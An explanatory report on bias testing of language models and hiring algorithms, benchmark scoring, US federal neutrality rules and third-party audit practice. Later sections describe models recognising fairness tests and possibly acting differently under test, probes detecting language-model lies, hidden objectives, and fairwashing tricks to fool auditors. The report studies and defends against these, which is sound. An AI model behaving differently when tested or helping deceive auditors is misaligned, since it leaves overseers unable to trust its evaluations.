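The gap is 2.12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.155 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Each job posting appeared in four pairs, which could make this interval too narrow, but Gao and colleagues got the same interval when they accounted for the repeated postings.

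A gap of 2.12 percentage points would mean an impact ratio of 0.96 if the model advanced 50% of white-named applicants, but 0.65 if it advanced only 6%.

Finally, the tester has to check what the names signal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a name can also suggest education, income or citizenship. A gap between the results for Emily and Lakisha may therefore partly reflect assumptions about class. Using many names for each group helps prevent one unusual name from driving the result, but it doesn't remove an association that most of the names share.

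A tester can also ask the models to identify an applicant's group. Keita and colleagues signalled race through club memberships and languages as well as names. Four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American applicants only 48% of the time and the white applicants 8%. When they did not, they mostly answered that they could not tell. The study's comparisons with white applicants are therefore partly comparisons with applicants whose race the models could not identify.

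### Early results

Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues measured these differences on a scale where +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. The racial differences were much smaller when names conveyed race, and the difference between black and white names was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination, removed most of the differences.

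In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan studied résumé retrieval, in which a model ranks résumés by how closely they match a job description. They used three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. When they swapped the names on the résumés, the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. Later researchers, whom Keita and colleagues cite, found that edits unrelated to identity also changed the outcome, so a tester should use the effect of a trivial edit as a baseline for the effect of a new name.

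OpenAI instead studied whether a chatbot treats its own users differently. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) argues that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can also remember a user's name and might give users named Ashley and Anthony different advice. The researchers compared single replies rather than whole conversations, because a different first reply could change what the user wrote next. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences between replies to different names reflected a harmful stereotype. Across hundreds of millions of users, even rare differences can form a pattern that no single user would notice.

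### Realistic details bring bias back

Tamkin and colleagues' results suggested that a developer could deal with bias by adding a sentence or two to the instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether that would work in conditions closer to real hiring. Karvonen and Marks swapped names on 111 real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With simple instructions, the racial gap in interview recommendations was under two percentage points in all four open models they tested.

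They then added the name of a real employer, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing Meta's phrases praising diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, made little difference.

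The bias was hard to predict. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

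The experiment was still simpler than real hiring. It covered one occupation and only two racial groups, and it used no detailed job descriptions. But it gives employers a good reason not to rely on a developer's general test. They should run the paired test again with their own instructions, vacancies and company description.

Removing names does not reliably prevent bias either. When Karvonen and Marks deleted names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to historically black colleges. *Beyond the Name* (2026) studies how models can infer ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names, but cautions that this alone does not prove an effect on hiring.

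Averages can also hide differences in how a model weighs qualifications. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) created freelancer profiles and systematically varied their skills, experience and demographic traits. The model they tested showed minimal discrimination on average, but the same qualifications counted for more in some demographic groups than in others.

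### Why the studies disagree

The direction of bias partly depends on the model. Of the 14 models in Gao and colleagues' study, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names. The 13 newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.0 points. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected for the pattern in the original data. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and used the same prompt throughout.

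Results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A model might therefore favour women for interview and still suggest paying them less. In a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women's names when choosing between candidates but gave women lower salaries.

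Part of the gap that Keita and colleagues found comes from wording. They described male applicants as "decisive" and female ones as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. The researchers then varied the adjectives separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in every case. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of eight combinations of model and recruiter role, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of gender has to keep the descriptions the same.

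How the tester presents the candidates may also change the result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models slightly favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but slightly penalised some of the same groups when they ranked appeals side by side. Lukk also had them divide $10,000 among several claimants. Racial differences averaged $36 when the appeals were identical apart from the names, and $121 when the stories differed too, which made the test less obvious.

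Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −0.5 to 0.2. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any they found for race or gender.

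Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to find out how small a bias they could detect. They estimated a planted effect of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the interval for the smaller effect included zero. Their method can therefore rule out large biases more confidently than small ones. In one of their checks, an apparent penalty for black names shrank from 0.32 to 0.01 once they noticed that the black and white names were on different applications.

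Side-by-side comparisons of otherwise identical applications were uninformative because the models ranked the candidates equally every time, whether the applications differed by race or only by a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They gave that answer for only 2% of requests in which the applications also differed in quality. Testers therefore have to vary the qualifications too, and give each group the strong applications equally often.

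Vohra and Ravikiran's study is the best evidence so far that recent models treat names about equally, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal instructions, included no employer's culture page, and switched reasoning off where possible. That is close to the simple setting in which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. It is still unclear whether the newest models would treat names about equally when given realistic company details.

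### Question-answering benchmarks

Developers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that anyone can put to a model. The best known for social bias is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). It has 58,492 items, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), and covers nine characteristics, such as age and religion, plus two combinations of characteristics.

An item might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then ask who was uncomfortable with the phone. The possible answers are the grandfather, the grandson and "unknown". In the ambiguous version nothing indicates who it was, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a sentence that identifies the person, for instance that the grandson couldn't work the app. Each item also has a version with the opposite question, who was comfortable with the phone. A model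 that picks the grandfather for the negative question and the grandson for the positive one is following the stereotype, while a model that picks the grandfather for both may simply be more likely to produce that word.

*MASCRDM* (2026) sets out the scoring. Let $r$ be the share of answers that match the stereotype, leaving out "unknown", and $A$ the model's accuracy on ambiguous items. Then

$$B_{\text{disambiguated}}=100\,(2r-1),\qquad B_{\text{ambiguous}}=100\,(1-A)(2r-1).$$

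Both scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means no bias in either direction. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 40 of its other 50 answers match the stereotype. Then $r$ is 0.8 and $A$ is 0.95, so the ambiguous score is only 3. The score is low because the model rarely guesses, even though four fifths of its guesses match the stereotype.

Leading models have little room left to improve on the ambiguous items. In May 2025, Anthropic reported over 99% accuracy on them and roughly 90% on the disambiguated ones in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its published document on the model's tests and risks. With scores this high, the benchmark can still detect a model that has become much worse, but it can hardly distinguish between good ones.

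A good BBQ score is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in real decisions. Lukk notes that such benchmarks measure stereotyped beliefs, whereas hiring and lending distribute jobs and money. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in salary negotiation advice. A model can learn to answer "unknown" when a question looks like a test of prejudice and still suggest a lower salary for a woman.

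Benchmark scores may also depend on how the tester accesses the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that scores obtained through a developer's programming interface may not apply to the chatbot the public uses. Its BBQ sample had 200 items, but only three were about disability and two about religion, too few to support conclusions about either.

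### What developers publish before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models perform much like earlier ones on bias and integrity. Its bias section covers political even-handedness, the BBQ benchmark and election integrity. The section does not include a paired test of decisions about jobs, loans or medical care, although Anthropic researchers devised such a test in 2023.

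OpenAI used Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios in its 2024 system card for the o1 models and reported BBQ accuracy in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google compared overall safety and refusal scores with the previous model's but gave no results by demographic group.

A hospital group that wanted to screen billing clerks with one of these models would find little help in the cards. The group would need selection decisions or ratings by sex, race, age and disability, with confidence intervals and the exact instructions. Although developers can reasonably say that they can't test every customer's use, hiring is a common and foreseeable one, and a paired test of a few typical hiring prompts costs little compared with training a model.

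### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers have recently put more effort into testing for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for stricter voter-ID laws and one to argue against them. Another model grades whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's model did the main grading, so small differences between the top scores don't mean much.

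OpenAI published a different test in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It checked for signs of bias, such as a model stating political opinions as its own or giving only one side of an issue. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed political bias. That figure partly reflects how rarely people ask about politics, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's percentages.

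Pairs of opposing political requests are harder to judge than name swaps. Two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same answer, but opposing political requests differ in substance, and the evidence may favour one side. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would be symmetrical but badly wrong. Somebody has to decide which questions are matters of opinion, and people with different politics will disagree about which ones are.

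### "Unbiased AI" in federal contracts

The US government nonetheless requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements.

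In December, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. It requires them to request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and the memorandum gives pairs of political prompts as an example. They may ask what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations, which could include the EU AI Act. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

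The memorandum sets no pass mark and doesn't define neutrality any further. The tests also fit the order poorly, because it forbids developers from *intentionally* building in partisan judgements, while a paired test measures only outputs. A model could score badly because of its training data, even if its developers had no such intention.

In August 2026 four civil-society groups objected to similar wording in a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government. EPIC (2026), a privacy group and one of the four, said that the draft used terms such as "objectivity" without explaining how to measure them. The groups warned that officials could choose their own benchmarks and press developers to adjust models to suit current politics. Vendors also objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments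 show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' association as saying that companies reselling somebody else's model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

The government's best argument is that any large buyer may specify what it wants, and that a model with slanted answers would be a poor tool for public servants. This argument supports the rule on factual accuracy, which testers can check against known answers. It is weaker support for neutrality, because a vendor can't tell in advance which result would breach the contract.

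GSA made some concessions in its final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, before a formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately. Vendors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government may still run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend a model at any time.

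The White House memorandum remains in force until December 2027 unless the budget office changes that date. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing both original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the accompanying memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore have to meet two different standards of neutrality, neither of which has a numerical limit.

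## How an outside audit is carried out, and what access it needs

An outside auditor uses test results, documents and interviews to form an opinion that other people can rely on. The field still lacks generally accepted standards, as the audit firm BABL AI acknowledges in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)*, but most auditors follow broadly the same steps.

### One audit from scope to follow-up

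Suppose the hospital group's audit firm is auditing the résumé tool. It first agrees on the scope with the group and the software company: version 3 of the tool, a cut-off of 70, and the past year's applications for billing clerk jobs. They also write down what the audit leaves out, such as the tool's use for hiring nurses, so that nobody can present the result as covering the whole product.

Auditors settle the audit criteria before any testing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) offers criteria for New York City's hiring law that go beyond impact ratios. Under these criteria, the auditee must justify which result it counts as favourable, such as an interview or a job offer. It must also make a person or team responsible for bias risks and give them influence over product changes.

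The next step is to map the system and the people it affects. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) distinguishes the model, the technology that contains it, and the whole process that leads to a decision. For the résumé tool, these are the scoring program, the screen on which recruiters see the scores, and the steps that end in ten invitations. Lam and colleagues note that if the screen spreads candidates over several pages, recruiters may mostly contact those on the first. In that case, the auditor should compare how many men and women reach the first page, as well as how many score 70.

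The auditors also collect documents, including the tool's version history, its data sources and the results of earlier tests. One item on Galdon Clavell's checklist is whether a digital signature covers the whole code package, which would let an auditor detect later changes. The records are often poor. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, and that many organisations lack effective logs. Staff also leave. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, examined a tool for allocating housing assistance that three successive teams had worked on.

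Auditors can run the tests themselves, which is called direct assessment, or check the auditee's evidence from its own tests, for example by watching an employee repeat a calculation, which is called indirect verification. According to BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, verification saves time and money and reduces the auditor's own liability. But it leaves important choices to the auditee. Suppose the software company discards 50 women's résumés because its program couldn't read them properly, and the tool had recommended none of the 50. The women's selection rate rises from 84 of 400 (21%) to 84 of 350 (24%), and the impact ratio rises from 0.7 to 0.8, just enough to pass. An auditor who repeats the calculation on the cleaned file will also get 0.8, and would need the original file to discover that the 50 women were left out.

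The auditors then judge whether they have enough relevant evidence and whether any errors are material, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decision. If the pass mark is 0.8, an error that changes a ratio from 0.93 to 0.92 is not material, but one that changes it from 0.81 to 0.79 is.

The more work auditors do, the more firmly they can state their conclusion. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that the auditee meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest otherwise. Neither level guarantees that the conclusion is correct. BABL AI aims for reasonable assurance but admits that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without its auditors noticing.

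The report should show whether the auditee met each criterion and what the auditors could not examine. BABL AI gives an overall opinion of pass, minor remediations or fail. Kim and colleagues propose four grades:

1. The auditors had inadequate access.
2. They had adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations, but the auditors lack evidence that it follows best practice.
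4. The system follows best practice.

The first grade is especially useful because an auditor who can't get the necessary data can give it instead of a pass or a fail.

Finally, the auditors should return to check whether the company fixed the problems. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, the next audit examines whether the organisation followed the earlier recommendations and, if not, what prevented it. The parties need to agree to this follow-up audit at the start, since a company that dislikes the findings has little reason to invite the auditors back.

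### Internal audit, criterion audit and assurance

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes an internal audit for companies that build AI. The company's own auditors work through scoping, mapping, document collection, testing and reflection before release. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and plan remedies.

Lam and colleagues instead model their "criterion audit" on financial auditing. It requires public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and at least partial publication of the results. Most of these researchers work at BABL AI, which sells such audits. They acknowledge that the audit can only be as good as the law or standard it is based on, and that overly narrow requirements could reduce it to a checklist.

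Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance" for a review that runs throughout a system's life and is meant to improve the system. The reviewers interview everyone from executives to the people affected, then rate the work at each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for the process and its outcome.

| | Raji and colleagues | Lam and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
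|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The company's own staff | An independent outside auditor | Independent outside experts |
| Timing | During development, before release | After the company has tested its system | Repeatedly, from the first idea onwards |
| Main evidence | Design records, interviews and tests | The auditee's evidence, which the auditor verifies | Interviews, documents, data and code |
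| Result | Remedies before release | Pass or fail against public criteria | One of four grades, with recommendations |

The case for starting an audit early is strong. One of Kim and colleagues' two trials concerned a tool for tagging business documents, which the company never put into use. The tool's designer described "building something that no one was asking for". An outside reviewer who had interviewed the intended users at the start might have saved the company the expense of building it.

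However, the trials are weak evidence that the full method works. In both, the researchers looked back at existing projects and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more than the assessment of outcomes. They also asked six experts for their views after giving them a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the method was sound, but one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

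A criterion audit is probably the most practical choice for a regulator that needs a clear answer. The outside auditor can also build on an internal audit by verifying the company's earlier tests and records.

### Pymetrics opens its code

In 2020 computer scientists from Northeastern University audited pymetrics, the vendor whose recruitment games Bommasani and colleagues later studied. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe this as a "cooperative audit", because the auditors were outsiders but had privileged access. They expanded on Raji and colleagues' steps and asked five questions:

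1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
2. Do the models use sex or race as inputs?
3. Could corrupt or deliberately biased training data get past the bias test?
4. Do safeguards prevent an employee from releasing a biased model?
5. Could the way pymetrics cleans its data make the bias test misleading?

Pymetrics gave the auditors source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, the working files in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was a blank template and the other seven came from finished client projects, but only one of the seven included its data. The auditors worked on a virtual machine, a remote computer that pymetrics set up to keep the code and data from leaking. They did not tell the company which tests they planned.

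The auditors found that the code applied the rule correctly and did not use sex or race as inputs. For the third question, they acted as a dishonest employer might and supplied manipulated data about existing staff. The program either removed the resulting bias or failed to produce a model that could pass the bias test. The fourth safeguard depended on people, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Pymetrics instead required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. On the fifth question, they found that the method of filling in missing values affected groups differently, but not enough to change the test's outcome.

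Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university and paid in full before it received the findings. The auditors published the contract and budget. They could also publish unfavourable results, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem.

In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that the company "passed this audit", subject to limitations. The limitations were substantial, because the auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as black women, and they did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Pymetrics itself drew the random sample of five projects. The auditors assumed it had acted in good faith, though they watched an employee build and release a model to check that the process matched the files.

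The auditors also could not see how the models treated real applicants. The bias test used stored results from earlier players, usually more than 10,000, with each group equally represented. Passing this test doesn't guarantee similar selection rates among the people who apply for a particular job, and Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in some positions.

*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, praises the audit's depth and openness but points out that the auditors published no bias figures for finished models. It also recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith. Ryan Carrier, who directs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, argued in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that without common standards, the reports from pymetrics and HireVue, another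 hiring-software company, were not audits.

### The dispute over HireVue

HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's audit firm, to examine software for screening early-career candidates. The software analysed recorded interview answers and games, then scored candidates in eight areas such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

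ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) sets out the four steps of an audit of HireVue's software. The auditors defined the use case, asked people how the software could fail them, ranked the concerns, and planned remedies with HireVue. They spoke to HireVue's staff, a client, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.

The audit prompted an analysis of the videos that HireVue set aside for human scoring, which a test of the scores alone could have missed. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos because they contained too little speech, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a key cause. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals to human reviewers. Closing that gap does not show that the affected candidates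 received fairer scores.

ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this line in a press release and called the audited product "a representative use case". However, ORCAA had warned in its report that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release named the scenario audited. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case, and that the one chosen overlapped substantially with most candidates' assessments. These replies answer the charge that HireVue hid the audit's scope, but calling the case "representative"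 still contradicts ORCAA's report.

ORCAA relied largely on documents and conversations about HireVue's own bias tests. It did not examine the code or training data, although Zuloaga said that HireVue had placed no limits on access. Under its rules, HireVue would withhold an assessment only if a gap was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word that it had carried out the remedies.

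The audit also left open whether high scorers do well at work, because ORCAA considered whether the software's scores matched those from trained human reviewers or psychometric tests. HireVue also had no data on candidates who gave up before starting. Zuloaga acknowledged in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that some groups may be less comfortable with machine-scored interviews, so the company's data could underrepresent them.

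### Simple rules and missing data in the Netherlands

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a set of fixed rules that gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180. The rules used the type of education, the student's age, and the distance to the parents' home. Each of these can be a proxy for ethnic origin.

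The auditors could read every rule in the algorithm, but they could not see any individual student's origin. DUO therefore asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for totals covering five years between 2014 and 2022. With these, the auditors could compare students of Dutch origin with those who were born outside Europe or had a parent born there. They could make only the comparisons for which they had totals.

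They also tried a clustering program that needs no information about origin. It groups students with similar recorded characteristics and looks for groups with unusual risk scores. Applied to more than 250,000 students, the program pointed to disparities that the official totals had already shown. This is encouraging, but without the totals, the program would only have shown that a cluster of vocational students who lived near their parents had high risk scores, and somebody would still have had to find out who those students were.

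In March 2024, after a separate investigation by the accounting firm PwC, the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in the checks.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs might cause a failure, while one with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures systematically. White-box access also lets the auditor study parts of a system separately, which helps when a filter hides a model's biased answers in most tests but leaves the model itself unchanged.

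Deeper access also makes it easier to find the cause of a difference. Without it, an auditor could remove career breaks from the résumés and see whether women's scores rise, but that tests only one explanation at a time. Casper and colleagues also want what they call "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. The pymetrics audit supports them, because reading the code established that race was not an input much more reliably than guessing from the scores would have.

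Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with access to the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send queries did not.

Some audits need much less. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs many decisions and each person's group, but not the model's internal workings.

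### What access, data and computing power each add

In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues tested how far these resources can replace one another. For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. Each classifier learned from its own set of 5,000 artificial records and took five inputs, one of which showed which of two groups a case belonged to. The researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the fairness gap, the difference between the groups' average predictions, varied widely.

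They then trained a second program, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. It learned from 1,155 classifiers with known gaps, and they measured its errors on 253 others. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it received, and its level of access. At the lowest level, it received only each classifier's final prediction. Higher levels added the raw score and then three hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

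| Resource | Range tested | Typical reduction in the probe's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4 to 100 | 4 to 10 percentage points, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
| Computing power | Probes of 500 to 200,000 parameters | 2 to 10 points |
| Access | Prediction only, up to all hidden layers | 1 to 3 points |

More queries and a larger probe helped far more than deeper access. That makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

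The result was different in a second experiment with 1,500 classifiers, where the simulated developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the result for a similar input from the opposite category. The researchers measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of honest and manipulated answers. A probe given only predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. With this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per classifier. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, which is too low to accuse a company of cheating based on a single answer.

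A third experiment tested how well probes detected lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. For some types of lie, deeper access made detection worse.

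The exact figures from the small classifiers should not guide a real audit. Hiring tools have many more inputs, and real applicants' data is messier than artificial records. The probe was also trained on over a thousand similar models with known fairness gaps, which no auditor of a single product will have. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for controlled research and say that their results don't represent all audit tasks.

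The ranking of the resources is more likely to carry over, at least for selection rates, because it follows from how those rates are calculated. It doesn't carry over to every question about bias, since the fairness experiment did not test whether the probe could find the cause of a gap or discover a small group that the model treated badly. The experiment also measured access only in terms of hidden layers, not code, training data or company records, and, most importantly, it assumed honest answers.

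### Showing auditors a fairer model

A dishonest organisation can mislead an auditor without falsifying its figures. It could program the résumé tool to add five points to women's scores when it detects the auditor's account, much as Volkswagen's software changed how its cars ran during emissions tests. It could also carefully select which genuine records to supply. Researchers call such efforts to make an unfair system look fair "fairwashing".

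Suppose the audit firm asks for the records of 200 men and 200 women from the software company's test. The tool had recommended 84 of the 400 women, so a random sample of 200 would include about 42 of them. The company instead chooses the records so that 60 people in each group were recommended. The impact ratio in the sample is 1.0, even though every record is real. If the auditor knew the true total of 84, the 60 would look suspicious, because a random sample would include that many less than once in 10,000 tries. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) showed how to choose records so that the sample also resembles the full data in other ways, which makes the deception harder to notice.

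The simplest defence is for the auditor to draw the sample, preferably from records outside the vendor's control. The hospital group has its own list of applicants and the scores they received. It can resubmit old résumés and compare the new scores with the originals, provided the vendor hasn't updated the tool and the tool gives consistent scores. If the vendor has altered 2% of scores at random, a check of 150 scores has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered score.

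Auditors can also send unannounced test résumés through ordinary customer accounts, but these work only if they look like real applications. The language models Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually identified otherwise identical applications as a test of bias, so a model might also behave differently during a test even if its developer never instructed it to.

Auditors can use logs to check what happened in normal use. A good log records each input, the score, the date and the version of the model, in a form that the company can't alter without being noticed. But if the company can choose what to record, the log may leave out the decisions that matter most.

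Cryptography can help show that the model in use is the one that was audited. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one number in the model produces a different hash. The company publishes the hash before the audit, and the auditors check that it matches the model they receive. The live system could still run another model, so the company also needs to prove that its live scores come from the model with the published hash. A zero-knowledge proof can show this for a particular score without revealing the model. *Trustless Audits Without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) also applies such proofs to training and to the audit calculation.

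These proofs take much more computing power than running a model, so they are hard to use for every decision a large model makes. They also can't show that the data are complete. A company could prove that it used the right model and calculated an impact ratio correctly, even if it had left 50 women out of the file.

### Trade secrets, privacy and compromises

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A competitor who obtained a model's weights could copy the product, and training data may contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to work out features of a model or extract some of its training data. An audit firm that also works for a rival vendor is an obvious concern.

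Some auditors think companies use these arguments too freely. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that trade secrets had become "a good enough reason" to keep algorithms secret. The arguments are also stronger against publishing a model than against showing it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The pymetrics audit offers a workable compromise. The auditors examined the code on a computer the company supplied, and the confidentiality terms covered only code, data and internal manuals. The company could still have useful detail removed from the report. At its request, the auditors redacted the section on how the company trains models and directed readers to a less detailed version in their academic paper.

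If the company instead runs the auditor's program itself and returns only totals, as Article 4a may require for sensitive data, the auditor has to confirm that the company ran the right test on the right records. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to reveal hidden layers might let the auditor make more queries. This arrangement suits both sides when the auditor is measuring selection rates, but it works poorly for detecting manipulated answers, because in their experiment extra queries did not help a probe that saw only predictions.

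AI companies have also begun inviting evaluators to work in-house. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. Embedded evaluators can see much more than outsiders, but they work under the company's conditions and may find it harder to stay independent.

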